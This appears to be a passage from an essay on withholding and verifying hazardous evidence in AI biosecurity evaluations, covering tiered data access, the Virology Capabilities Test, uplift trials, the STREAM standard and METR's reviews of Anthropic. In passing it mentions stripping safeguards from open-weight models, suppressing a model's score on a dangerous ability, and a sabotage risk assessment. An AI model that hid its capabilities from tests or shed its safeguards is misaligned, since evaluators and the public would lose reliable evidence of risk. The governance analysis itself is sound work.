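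IBBIS controls access to material from a single paper. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar controls for a whole class of data before researchers publish it. It focuses mainly on AI models that learn from genetic and protein data instead of ordinary text. Some developers already leave data on viruses out of training, and early evidence suggests that this makes their models worse at tasks involving viruses. But anyone who can download both the model and the missing data may be able to undo this precaution. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, a co-author, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*) that legitimate researchers should have access to such data, but that nobody should post it where downloads can't be traced.

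The proposal sorts data into five levels.

| Level | Kind of data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General data on the make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with a log of use |
| 2 | Data linking viruses to traits that matter in animal pandemics | Users prove their identity |
| 3 | Data linking viruses to traits that matter in human disease | Approval for each use |
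| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than known natural ones | Screening in advance |

For the top two levels, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a *trusted research environment*, in which researchers send in code to run on the data but never receive a copy of it. Staff check the results before releasing them. Health researchers in England analyse patient records this way through OpenSAFELY. The same arrangement might suit the chat logs from an uplift study, since an outside scientist could re-grade them without receiving a copy.

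The rules would apply only to new data, and to both privately and government-funded scientists. An independent board would write them, and researchers would classify their data before collecting it. Bloomfield and colleagues also want deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal, because US committees that control access to human genetic data can take months and their refusals are hard to challenge. Data on a pathogen causing a major outbreak would be exempt. That exemption would have to take effect very quickly, since delays do the most harm early in an outbreak.

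The levels are based on the assumption that data on how a virus behaves is especially important for dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that several models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if models can generalise well from such limited data. The proposal also depends on other countries adopting similar rules, because a dataset that one country restricts may be freely available in another.

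More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls in general, although Axios reported that they had endorsed the framework itself. The endorsement followed a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) call what the group endorsed "an entreaty" in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, the related article in *Science*.

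### The Virology Capabilities Test

The questions in a biology test for AI models are also a sensitive dataset. The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released in 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 expert virologists helped develop it. The announcement, *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, reports that experts with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8%.

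The test's scores are public, but its makers share the questions selectively. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5, as quoted in TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, described the test as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". The questions deal with practical knowledge that is difficult to find by searching the web, which makes the test informative and the answers worth protecting.

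According to SecureBio, the most valid test would follow a specific route to harm as closely as possible, but its makers might then have to keep all of it private and give up outside scrutiny. Similarly, a quiz about how locks work can be published, but a good score is little evidence of whether someone could open a particular safe. A test on that safe would be much better evidence, but its answer key would contain the combination. SecureBio thinks that sharing a private test with outside auditors and describing the method in detail helps "a little bit".

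Test makers also keep questions private to keep them out of models' training data, because a model that has memorised the answers will look more capable than it is. This reason no longer applies once models have become so good that the test is no longer useful, but a retired test may still be unsafe to publish because any hazardous information in it remains hazardous.

Sharing the questions with AI companies creates another problem, because the companies have an interest in the result. SecureBio warns that a developer could suppress a model's score on a dangerous ability while the ability itself kept improving. But without the questions, a developer cannot run the test before release, when a bad result can still change the decision to release the model. According to the announcement of the Virology Capabilities Test, public models had overtaken the experts many months before the test could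 confirm it.

*BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, sorts its content into three sets by risk. AI developers can use it to check models before release, while other biosecurity researchers would need extra vetting to see the most hazardous set. Access is simpler for a collection of scientific papers that researchers use to test ways of making a model forget dangerous knowledge. On the request form, CAIS and SecureBio's *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora*, applicants give their affiliations and the names of any collaborators, and agree not to share the collection without permission. The form includes an instruction to send an email if nothing arrives within 24 hours, which leaves little time for a thorough check. A light check may be reasonable if the main danger is an attention hazard from gathering relevant papers in one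 place.

### What AI developers publish about their own tests

AI developers run private trials as well as shared tests. Esvelt summarised OpenAI's January 2024 trial for the California Assembly. The trial involved 50 people with doctorates in biology and 50 students, who each had an hour to work with either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. GPT-4 produced no significant improvement, but the results did not show that people with and without it performed equally well. The summary gave readers the trial's size, the participants' backgrounds, the comparison and the main result.

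Anthropic disclosed similar kinds of information about its tests of Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed marking scheme. Anthropic published charts of the scores and the critical failures in the plans, but not the marking scheme or the plans. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than the internet-only group and had substantially fewer critical failures.

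Readers who cannot see the plans have more reason to question OpenAI's mildly reassuring result than Anthropic's worrying one. If graders are too harsh on plans made with a model, a trial can miss real uplift and the developer may release the model with too little protection, whereas if they are too generous, the developer may add safeguards it did not need. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop biological weapons. However, a company may also gain attention by reporting that its model is powerful.

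Naming a model that gave substantial help might create an attention hazard. In this case the risk was probably smaller, because participants used a version without safeguards and the public version had them.

Anthropic was also open about a much weaker result. In a 2024 pilot, eight people tried basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet, and the company found no evidence of uplift. It disclosed the number of participants and warned that the trial was very small. Publishing this let readers see how little the result could prove, and carried little risk because the procedures were basic.

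Shared tests make it easier to compare companies. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists the Virology Capabilities Test among the three most common publicly described biology tests that AI companies use. SecureBio runs a public dashboard with scores for models from nine companies over more than three years, so readers can follow the trend without seeing the questions. Private planning trials don't allow such comparisons, because each company chooses its own tasks, time limits and marking scheme. A higher score at one company may only mean that its graders were more lenient.

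## Checking conclusions when the evidence is withheld

A reader who cannot tell whether a company's graders were lenient has to decide how much to trust the company. People argued publicly about this in 2023, when policy papers cited biology tests as a reason to restrict AI models and few outsiders could inspect the evidence.

### The 2023 dispute over secret evidence

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that some highly capable models may be too dangerous to release with public weights. In *Propaganda or Science*, the blogger 1a3orn (2023) followed up every citation about biological risk in the paper and held its evidence to two standards. Researchers should show that a model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere, and that a lack of this information is what stops people from making a weapon. The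 main obstacle to building an atomic bomb, for example, is probably getting refined uranium, so a model that explained the physics would add little.

The experimental evidence traced back to the MIT classroom exercise, which had no group limited to search engines. The best of the remaining evidence came from Anthropic. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of its models, and the company concluded that a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than the internet alone would. It thought the effect was probably small but growing. 1a3orn objected that outsiders could not tell what "small" meant, or whether the experts had spent a similar time looking for the same information online. Anthropic could have answered the second question in a sentence without revealing anything hazardous.

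1a3orn also suspected that the foundation Open Philanthropy, which had funded many of the groups involved, was paying for research that would always reach the same conclusion. Commenters pointed out that the policy paper did not claim that existing models were too risky, and an employee of another funded organisation said that the foundation rarely asked for specific projects. But the criticism of the experiments does not depend on anyone's motives, because researchers can't find out that a model adds nothing without a comparison group.

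A SecureBio employee replied beneath the essay, agreeing that none of the papers showed that existing models increased the risk. However, the employee thought 1a3orn had overlooked that people who work on biological risk often base their views partly on evidence they consider too dangerous to share. The employee conceded that this makes errors hard to deal with, because someone who has misread a secret example is still wrong. Outsiders who never see the example cannot correct the mistake.

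The blogger mostly agreed but said that an organisation seeking laws on the basis of secret information must meet an unusually high standard in its reasoning, evidence and funding. The blogger thought it should set out its full account of the risk, explain what would count as evidence against it, and pay trusted opponents to work with it. The employee replied that security law often relies on secrets, such as what intelligence agencies know about nuclear weapons or spying. Another commenter cited Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction as a warning that governments can produce secret evidence when they need it.

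The comparison with security law only partly supports the case for secrecy. Legislators with security clearance can question an intelligence agency about its files, but they have no comparable procedure for inspecting a non-profit's private notes. The Iraq example also suggests that officials with access to secret evidence can still misread it.

The employee then broke the case for restrictions into four steps:

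1. Models without safeguards will soon meet both of 1a3orn's standards, if they do not already.
2. Safeguards, if they work, can stop finished models from giving dangerous help.
3. People can easily remove the safeguards from a model with public weights.
4. Making developers liable for misuse would therefore encourage safeguards that are hard to remove, and discourage further releases of weights in the meantime.

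Only the first step depended on information that would be hazardous to publish, so outsiders could examine the other three. Laying out an argument this way at least shows readers which part they have to take on trust.

In *Public Weights?* (2023), a personal post about his coworkers' study of Llama 2, Jeff Kaufman of SecureBio thought the study showed that people could easily remove a model's safeguards, but not whether existing models already made an attack easier. He guessed that a group without a language model would have done quite a bit worse, but a prediction market gave this only a 17% chance.

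### What later reviewers found

Complaints about missing information continued after the argument over these papers. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) compared four tests of whether chatbots help people plan an attack: the MIT exercise, RAND's study, OpenAI's trial and Anthropic's test of Claude 3. They found that the methods were immature and the reporting often lacked detail. Anthropic, for example, had not specified how many people took part or what expertise they had. Three of the four tests involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, so they may have been less independent of one another than they appeared.

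Peppin and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support popular fears about the models available at the time. They wanted future studies to cover all the steps to an attack, including equipment and laboratory skills, instead of only access to information. They reached their conclusion before Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, which had more worrying results.

Missing details can also distort a later summary. In a table, Peppin and colleagues recorded that Anthropic had found "minor uplift" from Claude 3 and that its statistical significance was unclear. But in the table's caption, they described every study with an internet comparison, which includes Anthropic's, as having found a non-significant increase. Anthropic could have prevented the confusion by publishing a sample size and a p-value, neither of which would help an attacker.

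Epoch AI found a similar problem in the report on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic set its threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times the internet-only group's score of 25%. That would seem to require a score of 125%, and Anthropic did not specify whether scores could go above 100%. Epoch AI accepted that developers may need to keep their marking schemes private. But it doubted that the danger of disclosure fully explained the omissions, because developers also left out apparently harmless details such as the range of possible scores and who had done the red teaming.

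Developers have a reason to test or report too little, since a bad result can create extra work before a release. Epoch AI looked at eight companies in June 2025 and knew of no published information from four of them on whether they had tested for biological risk. It still thought Anthropic was largely right to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the available evidence could not rule out that the model would seriously help an attacker. Evidence can therefore justify a precaution even if it is too poorly documented to show how large the risk is.

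### STREAM and outside attestation

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for what AI developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests in their model reports. The authors consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Threat relevance:** what kind of attack the test concerns, which scores would count as evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and at least one example question and answer.
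- **Construction and grading:** how many questions the test has, who or what grades the answers, and how far graders agree.
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the developer tested, which safeguards were on, and how the testers tried to get its best performance.
- **Model performance:** the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs.
- **Baseline:** how people performed on the test, or why a human comparison would not make sense.
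- **Interpretation:** what the developer concludes, what would prove it wrong, how long it had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed.

Developers can meet much of this standard without publishing a hazardous question. One STREAM example blacks out the sensitive parts of a question and its answer but leaves the structure visible. It also gives the approximate length of the longer redactions and ranks the question's difficulty against the rest of the test. A reader can then see what kind of task the model faced without getting a usable answer.

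Where a developer cannot safely publish a required detail, STREAM relies on *attestation*, a public statement by an independent party that has seen the withheld evidence. The developer gives the detail to a party such as a government AI safety institute and confirms in the model report that it has shared that specific information. The independent party then provides a relevant statement for the report. If both do this, scorers using STREAM do not mark the report down for the omission.

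Having an outside reviewer check the withheld evidence is much better than a bare claim that details were too sensitive to print, but the developer keeps a lot of control. It decides what to withhold and approaches the reviewer, who can confirm what a document contains but may not know about a test the developer never mentioned. Readers also have to trust the reviewer's competence, and the field is small. SecureBio, for instance, makes biology tests that AI companies use, and two of its staff co-wrote STREAM. If it attested to a company's results, it would be judging work close to its own.

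STREAM's 28 criteria judge only how well a developer reports a test. A developer could get a high score by fully describing a badly designed test, so McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe. The first version covers tests made up of questions or tasks for a model, and offers only preliminary guidance on uplift studies with human participants.

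### Working with an opponent

One weakness of attestation is that a developer may choose a sympathetic reviewer. 1a3orn suggests an *adversarial collaboration*, which addresses this by having people who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand on what result would count against each of them. An opponent who confirms an alarming result is more convincing than a friendly reviewer, because the opponent had a reason to find fault.

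This approach would have suited the Llama 2 study. Kaufman and a sceptic could have written down how well they expected a search-only group to do, then watched a grader mark both groups against the same private checklist. The sceptic would have needed to see the checklist to judge whether it was fair, but it need not have been published.

The organisation withholding the evidence still chooses which critics to invite, and it may reasonably refuse people it does not trust with dangerous information. It could reduce this problem by letting critics nominate several candidates and choosing among them. The chosen critic would also need the right to publish a disagreement, and to say if a confidentiality agreement prevents a full explanation. Even then, readers could not tell whether a different critic would have noticed something else.

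### Claims that a model cannot help

Developers have less reason for secrecy when they report that a model can't help an attacker. A single dangerous answer can show that a model is able to help, but publishing it creates the hazard. A claim that a model can't help depends on many failed attempts, and a developer can describe how thorough those attempts were without publishing anything that worked. It can disclose how many questions it asked, how often it repeated them, whether safeguards were off and how people without the model performed.

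The case for demanding this openness is also stronger because other people bear much of the risk if a reassuring result is wrong. STREAM asks developers to state what score, if any, would rule out a dangerous ability, and whether they chose it before the test. In one of its examples, a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, is strong evidence against expert-level skill in laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score is only weak evidence of danger and should lead to more tests, because multiple-choice questions are easier than real laboratory work. Epoch AI similarly considers poor scores more informative than good ones.

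This argument does not justify publishing all the evidence for a negative result. The answer key is still hazardous, and a technique that failed to get dangerous help from one model may work on its successor. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers publish the hours their testers spent, but readers would still have to trust that the testers tried as hard as they claimed and that the developer did not leave out a test with less reassuring results.

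### Redaction rules in state law

US states have begun to set rules for redaction in AI safety documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks but lets them redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The law does not require them to get an independent statement about the redacted material.

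The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also allowed redactions for public safety and trade secrets. But it would have let state officials request a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required, so they could have read more than the public. When the governor signed the Act in December 2025, she and lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it closer to the Californian law. It takes effect in January 2027.

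These provisions resemble the practice of biosecurity researchers, but lawmakers could have taken the idea from the many industries where regulators let companies protect trade secrets. The influence of biosecurity practice on STREAM is much better documented. McCaslin and colleagues cite the Frontier Model Forum's work on information and attention hazards, and they consulted biosecurity experts about which criteria were too sensitive. They also point to older reporting standards in clinical medicine and machine learning as models for their own work.

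### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The closest thing to a long-running trial of attestation concerns risks other than biological weapons. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports after seeing material withheld from the public. Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The risk report assessed whether Anthropic's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. METR acknowledged that its methods at the time would not stop a developer trying to game the process. METR (2026) later received an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, and its review also covered the redactions for the public version.

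METR's access did not prevent it from criticising Anthropic. In May 2026 it published its view that another of the company's reports did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research (METR, 2026). One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

That report also exposed a gap in the arrangement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, although it relied heavily on internal evidence that Anthropic only summarised. METR did not assess whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. A redaction shows readers where something is missing, but a developer that summarises its evidence from the start has nothing to redact. A rule about redactions therefore needs to cover evidence that was never in the document.

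Anthropic's next report showed why it helps to have someone read both versions. In the public version, from August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it gave a central estimate just short of a doubling and added that the true speed-up could plausibly be more than double. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version would have had less reason to suspect this.

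On the same day in November, METR published its own assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff more than eleven weeks. METR's team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

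Under the terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

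METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents. It also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to interpret it. This warning is useful because readers might otherwise assume that secret evidence is decisive.

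METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's version of a public index of AI ability gave 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of them gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers can see that the index alone leaves much uncertainty, but they cannot tell how far the withheld evidence should reduce it. Qualifications also get lost easily. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised an Associated Press story about the finding in one sentence, which omitted the range and the limit to well-specified tasks.

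Two METR employees co-wrote STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues thought would be fairly simple to extend to AI systems that improve themselves. However, METR attributes its right to disclose redactions to its own transparency policy. The overlap in staff makes it plausible that biosecurity had some influence on METR's approach, but does not establish it.

Anthropic's reason for secrecy also differs from the usual one in biology. Details that speed up other developers' work could be hazardous if faster progress makes AI more dangerous. They are also commercially valuable, and an outsider cannot tell which concern led to a particular redaction. These secrets should lose much of their value as competitors make the same discoveries, so Anthropic could agree in advance to release the evidence after a year or two, unless a reviewer found a continuing danger. A similar promise would be much riskier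 for the answer key to a biology test, because the answers may become easier to use as AI models improve.
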